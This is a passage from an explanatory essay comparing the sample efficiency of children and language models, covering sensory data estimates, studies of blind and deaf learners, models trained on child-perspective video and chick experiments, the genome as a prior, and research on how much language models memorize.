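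Text is repetitive too, so a fair comparison would compress both the text and the child's input. Zheng and Meister use the classic estimate that English contains about one bit of information per character, an eighth of the space a character normally takes up. By that estimate, Qwen3's 144 terabytes of text would shrink to 18. Video probably shrinks much more than that, but without a measurement of the child's compressed input, we can't say whether the child or the model would have more data.

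The figure for behaviour instead measures how much information affects what a person does. Zheng and Meister give the example of an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits a second. They find similar rates in very different activities. Someone solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for 5.5 seconds and takes in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. A champion at memorizing binary digits takes in 5 bits a second. Reading and recognizing objects are faster, at up to 50 bits a second, but this is still negligible compared with what the eyes send.

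At 10 bits a second, a twelve-year-old has taken in about 250 megabytes, which is 70,000 times less than the compressed text. The gap is again nearly as large as the one from counting words. If this is the right measure, the senses account for almost none of it.

This figure probably isn't the right measure of learning, though. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it describes how quickly a person can settle the outcome of a task. Much of the complexity of behaviour comes from elsewhere, such as the body and lower-level control of movement. Xie and Alanwar cite a similar objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to unconscious control of movement. A child may also learn from things it never acts on. A network that learns by predicting its input gets feedback on every part of that input, and the brain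 may do something similar.

Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious visual learning extracts very little information. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and this changed the wiring of their visual cortex. But even a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. The argument works for simple statistics such as the angles of lines, which are the same all over the visual field. It doesn't cover learning what hundreds of people look like, how to get around a town or what happens to a glass when it falls, and these seem more relevant to intelligence.

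There may be a correct figure for the data a child learns from, somewhere between the retina's output and the 10 bits of behaviour. But those two differ by a factor of two million, so we cannot tell by counting bits whether the senses make up the gap in data between children and language models.

### People born without sight or hearing

A better test is to look at people who receive much less sensory data. By the estimates from the 1980s, sight supplies about 90 percent of the sensory data that people normally receive. A child born blind would have received about 30 terabytes from the other senses by age twelve, and a deafblind child about 28.

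If people were intelligent because of the sheer amount of sensory data they receive, blindness should be a severe intellectual handicap. Frank's formula for small language models gives a rough estimate of the effect. If each doubling of the data removes 20 percent of the avoidable error, losing nine tenths of the data roughly doubles that error. The formula may not apply to brains, but blind people show no general deficit of this kind. They reach the same range of intelligence as everyone else and do well in intellectually demanding work.

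Blind people know a good deal about how things look. Xie and Alanwar review studies in which people born blind judged the shape, texture and size of animals. Their answers largely agreed with sighted people's, with colour the main exception. Blind and sighted adults also had the same understanding of why objects have the colours they do. The blind participants had learned much of this from language, and a model trained only on text learns part of it too.

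Sight seems to help children start learning words, but they can learn language without it. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, most of them toddlers, with those of several thousand sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though they varied a great deal, and they used much the same kinds of words. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind child of about three used "look" to mean exploring with her hands.

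Hearing, by contrast, supplies only about one percent of sensory data by the same estimates, but most children receive language through it. Deaf children who grow up with a sign language learn it as their first language, so the brain can learn language through sight as well as hearing. Xie and Alanwar note that signing activates the same brain areas as speech does in hearing people.

But many deaf children have not had a sign language to learn. In Nicaragua, deaf children mostly used gestures improvised at home until a newly expanded school brought many of them together. Within two cohorts of pupils, they had created a new language with a complex grammar. The innovations came from children who joined before about age ten. Adults who, as children, had learned only the early, simpler form did worse at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Learners got better at this as they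 acquired more words for mental states.

These children had nearly all the usual sensory data and still had lasting difficulties, while blind children lose most of that data and do fine. This suggests that a small amount of language matters more than a large amount of vision, at least for some abilities. The evidence is limited because children without a shared language also miss out on conversation and schooling, and because reasoning about beliefs is only one part of intelligence. Adults who lose most of their language after brain damage can still solve algebra problems, so thinking doesn't depend on language at every moment.

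A defender of the sensory explanation can reply that blind and deafblind people still have touch and can still act on the world. If touch carries a million bits a second, it supplies about 25 terabytes by age twelve, which is more than LeCun's original text corpus. Touch can also replace some of what sight provides. In one experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, blind people learned to perceive a scene from a camera image projected onto the skin of their backs.

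Acting also makes data more useful. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun describes how eight-month-old babies in high chairs repeatedly drop their toys and watch them fall. By ten months they have learned that objects fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. A baby who drops a toy chooses what to find out and sees the result at once, whereas a language model in pretraining receives whatever text comes next.

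This reply is plausible, and evidence from deafblind people can't refute it, because they can still touch and act. That evidence is also limited. Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she learned language from words spelled into her hand when she was nearly seven. People who are deafblind from birth often have other disabilities with the same cause, which makes comparisons difficult. But if a modest amount of the right kind of experience is enough, then quantity doesn't explain the difference, and a learner that needs only a modest amount is sample-efficient.

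### Training models on a child's view

Researchers can also study the question by training an artificial network on video of what a child sees, usually without labels, and then testing what it can recognize. The main source is SAYCam, a collection of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for a couple of hours a week.

*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, by Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024), describes networks trained on 200 hours of video from one child, with no special assumptions about objects or space built in. On tests such as recognizing objects, the best of them averaged about 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. This suggests that a learner without such assumptions can get quite far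 in vision with a small part of a child's experience.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a child aged 6 to 25 months, about one percent of the child's waking life over those months. Their network learned to match video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances spoken at about the same time. They tested it by giving it a word such as "ball" and four pictures to choose from. Over 22 words, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did only modestly better than chance with pictures of objects in unfamiliar styles.

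The result was notable because some psychologists had thought that children need inborn assumptions about language to learn what words refer to. A year later, Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with more than 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from all three children and found that networks could learn word meanings from each child's footage. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) found that the original network could also recognize some objects whose names it had never learned.

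However, a two-year-old can do far more than match a few dozen words with pictures. These experiments cannot show whether the shortfall comes from the learner or from the missing 99 percent of the data. An earlier study, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), estimates that the SAYCam footage amounts to about one week of visual experience, so matching a child of two and a half would take about 100 times more. It adds that a hundredfold increase in data has sometimes led to large qualitative improvements in other models. Video also leaves out touch. The best networks in that study needed artificial help during training, such as copies of the images with distorted colours.

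More footage might not help with learning words as much as hoped. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) used an existing image-and-text model to measure how often children see what people around them are talking about, and found that such moments are relatively rare compared with the captioned images that developers use. A child may hear "ball" when the ball is under the sofa, or see a ball while adults discuss dinner. Children therefore learn from worse-matched data than models normally get, which counts in their favour when comparing sample efficiency.

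### Newborn chicks

Researchers can control everything a chick has seen, which they can't do with a child. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) compared chicks with vision transformers, which process images using much the same design that language models use for text. They have a reputation for needing especially large amounts of data, because they start without assumptions about how images are organized.

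The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object they could see was on a screen, rotating through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks saw that object from 11 new ranges of angles, with an unfamiliar object on the opposite screen. Chicks stay close to the first object they see, so the researchers measured recognition by how much time the chicks spent near each screen. The chicks did well at recognizing the object from all the new angles.

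The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated chick moved around it and recorded up to 80,000 small images at 10 a second, or about 2.2 hours of video. The vision transformers went through these images 100 times. Their only training signal was time. Training taught each network to represent images from the same 300 milliseconds similarly, on the principle that things seen close together in time are usually the same object.

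The trained networks performed as well as the chicks or better, except that the smallest ones did somewhat worse than the others. They improved steadily as the number of images grew. The apparent data gap disappeared when the networks and the chicks had the same surroundings and the same task. In this case, the gap had come from comparing animals with networks trained on millions of photographs of thousands of kinds of objects.

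The test did give the networks one advantage. To get answers from them, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top, using 11,000 labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and tested it on the remaining range. The chicks never received labels and had seen only one object from one range. So although the main network had to learn useful features from the same limited view as the chicks, the classifier learned to use those features with much more help. The chicks, however, may have hatched with a good deal already built into their brains. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary networks can learn basic object recognition from little data, but it doesn't extend to language or reasoning, where the data gap is largest.

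### Video is plentiful, but models learn less from it

If children's advantage came mainly from the amount they see, developers could easily give models the same advantage. LeCun notes on his slide that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, so a company could quickly collect as many hours of video as a child is awake in four years. Most of this video wouldn't look like a child's surroundings, and a model can't pick up or drop anything, but plenty of footage shows objects falling.

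So far, networks have learned much less from video than from text. LeCun told James Manyika of Google that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before the success of language models, hoping that a system that could predict video would come to understand the world. Predicting video proved much harder than predicting text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is finite. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable.

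LeCun's proposed solution is a different kind of learner, called JEPA, which turns each scene into a simplified internal description and predicts the next description instead of the next set of pixels. This lets it ignore details such as where each drop of water from a broken bottle will land. According to The Next Web, LeCun says his new company's video models can already detect when something physically impossible happens on screen.

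If he is right, children have plenty of data, but their efficiency depends on extracting what matters from it. Existing networks would not match a child just by receiving as many bytes. Much of the explanation would then lie in the learner, including whatever the brain already has at birth.

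## Whether evolution did the equivalent of pretraining

A language model starts training with random parameters, while a newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If evolution did much of the learning in advance, then counting only what people see and hear after birth is unfair to the model, whose training text has to supply what people get from both evolution and experience. The small size of the genome, which has to hold nearly everything people inherit biologically, counts against this idea, as does how quickly people learn things that none of their distant ancestors did.

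### How a prior replaces data

Suppose a learner has to find the one correct rule among $2^{30}$, or about a billion, and each observation eliminates half of the remaining wrong rules, which amounts to one bit of evidence. With a flat prior, which treats all the rules as equally likely, the learner needs about 30 observations before the correct rule reaches even odds. If the prior gives the correct rule a probability of 1 in 32, the learner needs only about 5. In general, finding a rule with prior probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of evidence.

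A prior can only favour some rules at the expense of others. For example, a prior might give a probability of 1 in 32 to each of 31 rules and divide the remaining 1 in 32 among a billion others. If one of the billion is correct, the learner needs about 35 observations, five more than with a flat prior. So a prior saves data only when it favours rules that hold in the learner's surroundings.

There is also a limit on how much a prior can save an ideal learner. An ideal Bayesian learner considers every possible hypothesis, weights each one by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted so far, and predicts with the weighted average. Take a particular prior, $g$, that someone could write down in $K$ bits. Then take an ideal learner that has no idea which prior is best, and so gives an equal weight of $2^{-K}$ to every prior that $K$ bits could describe. The probability that this learner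 assigns to any sequence of observations $x$ is an average that includes the probability under $g$:

$$P_{\text{ideal}}(x) = \sum_{h} 2^{-K} P_h(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-K} P_g(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns these probabilities into total error, measured in bits:

$$-\log_2 P_{\text{ideal}}(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 P_g(x) + K$$

A prior $g$ that contains $K$ bits reduces an ideal learner's cumulative error by at most $K$ bits, however much data the learner sees.

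The bound holds only because the ideal learner can consider every alternative and weigh them all correctly, and no real learner has enough computation for that. A neural network trained in the usual way misses much of what it could learn from its data. A short program that improves learning can therefore reduce total prediction error by far more bits than it contains. Suppose a 10-kilobyte (80,000-bit) program improves a language model's predictions by 0.1 bits per token. After 800,000 tokens it has saved as many bits as it contains, and after 10 trillion tokens it has saved a trillion. If the genome specifies a better learning procedure, the genome's size hardly limits the benefit.

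### What fits in the genome

The human genome has a little over 3 billion base pairs and about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record. Three billion positions therefore hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, but that is the size of a text file that spends a whole byte on each letter, four times as much as necessary. (People inherit a copy of the genome from each parent, but the two are nearly identical, so the second adds little.)

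Only 1 to 2 percent of the genome, or 7.5 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. The rest includes switches that control when and where genes are active, which matter a great deal for building a brain, and long stretches with no known function. The genome's 750 megabytes also have to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body.

Patel argues that this is too little space for a pretrained model, and the corrected figure makes the gap four times larger. At two bytes each, the 5 trillion parameters he attributes to a leading model take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. A complete list of the brain's connections would take up about 450 terabytes, since there are roughly 100 trillion of them and it takes about 36 bits to specify which of 86 billion neurons each one leads to. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch between the wiring and the genome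 at six orders of magnitude or more. Evolution therefore can't have passed down a finished set of connections the way a company can copy a finished model.

The size of the genome still doesn't rule out detailed inborn knowledge of language, even for an ideal learner. An average person has received about 180 million tokens of language by age twenty. A learner that guessed each token at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 would have a loss of 16 bits per token, or 2.9 billion bits in all, which is less than half of what the genome can hold.

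Spread over the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, the genome's 6 billion bits come to 0.0004 bits per token. Lacking a genome would make little difference to an ideal learner over a training run that long. So if evolution does explain why models need so much text, networks must be far from ideal learners. Either the genome specifies a better way to learn, or networks are extremely slow to rediscover what it contains.

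### Wiring rules and rewards

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the need to compress the brain's wiring into the genome the "genomic bottleneck". He explains that the genome contains rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. These rules are enough to produce a good deal of behaviour without training. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups fostered by a mother of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents.

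Natural selection can favour abilities that are present at birth. Zador compares a species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth with one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If the two end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second because fewer of its young die before they can reproduce. Learning is an advantage when surroundings change too fast for evolution to keep up, or when it leads to a higher adult level. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local ones are.

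Inheritance can also speed up learning without supplying what is learned. Rats have neurons that each become active in a particular place, and together these work as a map. A pup already tends to form such maps when it first leaves the nest, but it has to explore a place to map it. Zador thinks something similar might help children learn language faster. His best examples, though, are animals that learn little, and he describes humans as an outlier because they spend so much longer learning.

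Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used artificial networks to study whether a small set of rules can produce a working network. In one method that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes, a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used this kind of indirect encoding on two tasks, including telling whether a count is odd or even. The generated networks did as well as networks trained directly, and their connection strengths were far more compressible. This makes it plausible that a modest genome can specify useful circuits, at least for simple tasks with a regular structure. A genome couldn't encode a list of capital cities this way, because no short rule generates one.

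The genome could also specify what the brain tries to learn. In Patel's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, says that AI developers have neglected this possibility. They usually train a network with one mathematically simple loss function, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many loss functions for different parts of the brain, and that these switch on at different stages of development, which would together act as a curriculum.

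This theory has to explain how an inborn reward could apply to things that didn't exist when it evolved. Marblestone borrows an answer from Steven Byrnes. Older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, contain simple reflexes, including a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Other parts learn to predict when the flinch will happen. Their predictions can draw on everything the person has learned, so eventually the word "spider" is enough to set off alarm, even though the reflex responds only to movement. A few inborn reactions can therefore attach value to an enormous range of learned ideas, and they would take up very little of the genome.

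There isn't much direct evidence that this accounts for sample efficiency, and Marblestone doesn't claim to know the answer. Ilya Sutskever gave Patel an example that is consistent with the idea. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that people use emotions to judge how well they are doing before the final result arrives, so they can learn without waiting for it. But the man had trouble making decisions, which isn't the same as needing more examples to learn.

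### Amodei's comparison and Sutskever's objection

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he thinks the phases of a model's learning fall between the timescales on which humans adapt. Those timescales run from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reactions. He placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and what a person learns on the spot, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. His main reason was that a model starts with random weights, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He added that he doesn't know the full answer.

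Comparing pretraining to evolution is reasonable up to a point. Pretraining turns a network that can't learn anything from a prompt into one that can, much as evolution produced brains that can learn. But pretraining also teaches the model history, chemistry and Python, which evolution can't have stored and which people have to learn after birth. So it makes sense to place pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, but Amodei gives no way to tell where. If 99.9 percent of a model's tokens go towards catching up with evolution, the remaining gap in sample efficiency is modest, but if only half do, the gap is nearly as large as before. Patel also objects that trained models still need far more practice than people to learn each additional skill, even though they should have caught up with evolution by then.

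Three months earlier, Sutskever had given Patel a different reason to doubt that evolution explains human efficiency, though he accepts that it explains a lot about sight, hearing and movement. All our ancestors needed excellent control of their bodies, as squirrels do, so people may have inherited an extremely good prior for it. Sutskever also thinks that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

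People's distant ancestors didn't do algebra or write software. Because people reliably learn such recent skills anyway, Sutskever concludes that they probably just have better machine learning, and that a complicated prior is not the explanation. A mathematics degree takes years, but its textbooks contain only a few million words. He also includes language, which is a weaker example because people have been speaking for long enough that selection could have shaped their brains for it, and researchers still disagree about how much knowledge of language is inborn.

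A defender of the evolutionary explanation can answer that new skills reuse old abilities. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet reading relies on roughly the same small patch of visual cortex in people all over the world. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that this is because reading takes over circuits that evolved to recognize objects. Arithmetic may build on the sense of quantity that infants and many animals have, and programming may build on planning.

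Zador notes that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and there is no evidence that their brains work on fundamentally different principles from a mouse's. He infers that language and reasoning may have been fairly easy to add once the brain's older foundation had evolved. However, mathematics can't simply be a use of language, since some people who lose most of their language can still do algebra.

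Reusing inherited abilities for new tasks weakens Sutskever's objection but doesn't remove it. A sense of quantity helps with counting sheep, but not obviously with proofs about infinite sets. And if an inherited ability is general enough to help with both tracking animals and debugging software, it's hard to distinguish from the better learning Sutskever has in mind. Whether the ability has a short description then matters more than the disagreement. If it does, researchers might be able to write it down or have a network learn it with little compute, without repeating evolution.

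### Games without familiar cues

Experiments can measure how much priors help by removing them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same rules and layout, and three more that changed the controls or the direction of gravity. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them to finish as quickly as possible, but didn't explain the goal.

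| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
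| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the picture so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. With all the visual cues masked, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from \$1 to \$2.25. The 20-minute average may be too low, because the people who struggled most may have been the ones who quit.

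For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when it had unfamiliar graphics. The agent took about 4 million actions either way. In further tests, hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player did not significantly affect the agent's performance, because it had no prior knowledge of things like keys or ladders.

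The masked cues explain only part of the difference in efficiency. Unfamiliar graphics reduced people's advantage in the small game from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the full game, masking everything made people 11 times slower, so they took 20 minutes. At 3,000 actions a minute, that is 60,000 actions, still about 65 times fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. The agent used a 2017 method, and newer methods learn faster, so the remaining gap would be smaller today.

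People also kept many of their expectations in the main experiment's hardest version, such as that objects fall, that the left arrow should move something left, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues tried playing a version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled, they found it extremely hard, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Some of the remaining gap must come from priors that the main experiment left in place.

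None of this shows how much people owe to evolution in particular, because adults have also had decades of experience, which is how they know that keys open doors. The cues that mattered most in the game do seem to be the ones that children grasp earliest. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and start grouping similar things at three to five months, but quick recognition of particular objects comes at 18 to 24 months. We would expect that order if the most valuable priors were inborn or nearly so, but also if infants simply learned the most useful things first.

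The agent's results also show how compact a useful prior can be. When things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many steps, probably because its convolutional network applies the same processing to every part of an image. That design is in effect a prior that similar-looking things are similar, and it takes very little code. The reward mattered even more. A standard agent rewarded only for finishing did not come close to succeeding in 10 million steps. The agent that succeeded was also rewarded for curiosity, the sort of addition Marblestone thinks evolution made.

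Priors hurt people's performance here too. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, people assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a network a prior

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to install a prior in a network. They started from a Bayesian model of artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB", and the prior favours languages with short rules. They sampled thousands of languages from this prior. For each one, they trained a copy of a network on a few strings, tested it on others, and adjusted the original network so that the next copy would learn better. This procedure,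 called meta-learning, produces starting parameters from which the network can learn a new language quickly.

They then tested it on 56 languages it had never seen. An ordinary network of the same design needed about 10 times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score. The network with the installed prior nearly matched the Bayesian model. It also needed at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took up to seven days.

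The benefit almost disappeared on real English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The prior lowered perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when data was scarce. The largest gain was in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, where perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2. The prior also helped with sentences that repeat a structure many times, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". But a prior for simple repeating patterns captures only a little of what there is to learn about English.

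In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that meta-learning gave the network only good starting parameters, not a prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the evidence throughout learning, but nothing in the network's later training does that. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes over the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted its training strings more closely and got worse at predicting new ones.

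The original test had also covered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network would have seen in training. Well and colleagues tried longer strings in a language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network could tell where a string should end only if it had at most 38 As, and 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the rule, so it would get every length right. This is a serious objection to calling the network's knowledge a prior over rules. The tenfold saving on common strings remains, but it came from good starting parameters, and the genome is too small to store those for a whole brain.

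A prior that comes from a short program is a better model of what evolution could have provided. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on moving patterns before any text. Each pattern is a 12-by-12 grid of cells, and each cell changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. A small random network sets the rule for these changes, which differs for every pattern. To predict what comes next, the model has to work out the rule from what it has seen so far. The patterns contain no words and no facts about the world.

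After training the models on 164 million tokens of these patterns, Lee and colleagues trained them on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The largest model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 98 billion tokens of text, ended with 6 percent lower perplexity than one trained from scratch, and reached that model's final level 1.6 times faster. In another comparison, training first on the patterns gave 5 percent lower perplexity than training first on ten times as many tokens of good-quality text. Gains on reasoning tests were uneven. A smaller model's score on school mathematics rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent with 32 attempts per problem, while its score on a mixed set of reasoning tasks rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent with four attempts.

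Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones and contain the induction heads that in-context learning seems to need. Finding an earlier match is the first of an induction head's two steps, and models trained on the patterns had 22 times as many heads that could do it as untrained models had. So a network can acquire part of the mechanism for in-context learning without being trained on text.

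The result also illustrates why the bound on priors doesn't apply to real networks. A 6 percent fall in perplexity is about 0.09 bits per token. Lee and colleagues found that the improvement held steady through training, so over 98 billion tokens it adds up to nearly 9 billion bits, more than the human genome contains. The program that generates the patterns would fit in a few kilobytes, and an ideal learner could have saved only tens of thousands of bits by knowing it. Ordinary training must therefore leave a lot of room for improvement, and evolution could have found improvements of this kind and stored them in a small part of the genome.

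However, learning 1.6 times faster is a small improvement compared with a data gap of ten-thousandfold or more. Closing even a ten-thousandfold gap would take about 20 such improvements, each multiplying the last. Lee and colleagues haven't tested the method on the trillions of tokens that leading models use. In their longest run, the speedup grew with the amount of text. With larger sets of cell states, though, the benefit of adding pattern tokens peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off.

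## Whether needing trillions of tokens is a sign of memorization

Neither sensory input nor evolution clearly accounts for the data gap, so at least part of it probably comes from how slowly networks learn from text. The pessimistic argument is that they learn slowly because they memorize. A model that stores particular examples would have to see nearly every case, and more text would only give it more examples to reproduce.

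### Learning a fact takes many exposures

The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments with invented facts, which can't appear anywhere else in a model's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model on all the biographies and then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

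When the training data contained only one wording of each person's biography, the model could complete the sentences it was trained on but answered almost none of the questions. A larger model or longer training did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when the biographies came in several wordings or had their sentences shuffled. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internals and found that a model trained on varied wordings attached nearly all of a person's details to the name, so a question containing the name was enough to retrieve them. A model trained on a single wording spread the details over the other words of the biography and could retrieve them only by reciting it.

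The pessimistic argument depends on this kind of memorization, but the same experiments also produced evidence against that argument. When only some of the people had varied biographies, the model also got better at answering questions about everyone else. It had evidently learned a general way of storing facts about people and applied it to those it had read about in only one wording.

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li tested how many exposures to a fact a model needs to store it, counting each appearance in training, in any wording, as one exposure. Models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, but only about 1 bit with 100. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact had 100 exposures, the models' capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold. It fell only twofold when the useful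 text began with a marker, similar to a web address at the top of a page. The number of exposures needed therefore depends partly on what else is in the training text.

A model can start to recall facts well before 1,000 exposures, though still long after the first. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, for a total of a billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Their models, which had about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between about 10 and 100 exposures.

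Larger models seem to learn facts more effectively. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding that models with 7 billion parameters do so considerably better than models with 1 billion. The relationship between how often a fact appears in the training text and whether a model learns it is also noisy. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times.

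Toddlers need many repetitions too. But an adult can often remember where a new acquaintance works after hearing it once, and a model that trains on that sentence once usually can't. (It can answer immediately if the sentence is in its prompt, so the slow part is storing facts in the parameters.)

But slow storage is odd for a learner that only memorizes, since a tape recorder, for example, needs just one exposure. If anything, these experiments show that language models are poor at rote learning, which would make them need a lot of data whether or not they also learn rules.

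### Text that models store word for word

Models do store some text exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first half, and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because even a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90 percent would have only a 0.5 percent chance of producing the whole sequence.

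Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the opening chapter, it reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter novel. Nobody fully understands why models memorize some passages and not others. Famous books probably appear many times in the training text as copies, extracts and quotations, which would fit the experiments on exposures.

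A model can also complete a passage exactly without having stored it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, then gave them the openings of passages from the training text and of passages they had never seen. With a very small training set, the models could complete every training passage. As the training set grew, their success rate on training passages fell until it was almost the same as on unseen ones. The passages they still completed were predictable enough for a model to get right without having read them.

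### How much a model has room for

Morris and colleagues also measured how much a model can memorize at all. They trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no rules to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the amount stored is

$$M = n \log_2 V - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

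where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct token at position $i$. The first term is the information in the data, and the second is the model's remaining error in bits. With the vocabulary of 2,048 tokens that they used, each token contains 11 bits. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, $M$ rose and then levelled off at a ceiling, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of very different sizes.

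At that rate, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, could store about 1.5 trillion bits. At about one bit per character, its 15 trillion training tokens carry about 4 bits each, or 60 trillion in all. The model therefore has room for only about 2.4 percent of what it read. The table applies the same calculation to other models. (GPT-3 read about 300 billion tokens, sampled from the half-trillion that OpenAI had collected.)

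| Model | Parameters | Capacity in bits | Training text in bits | Share it could store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's GPT-2, trained on 24 million words | 124 million | 0.45 billion | 0.13 billion | All of it |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 630 billion | 1.2 trillion | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1.5 trillion | 60 trillion | 2.4% |
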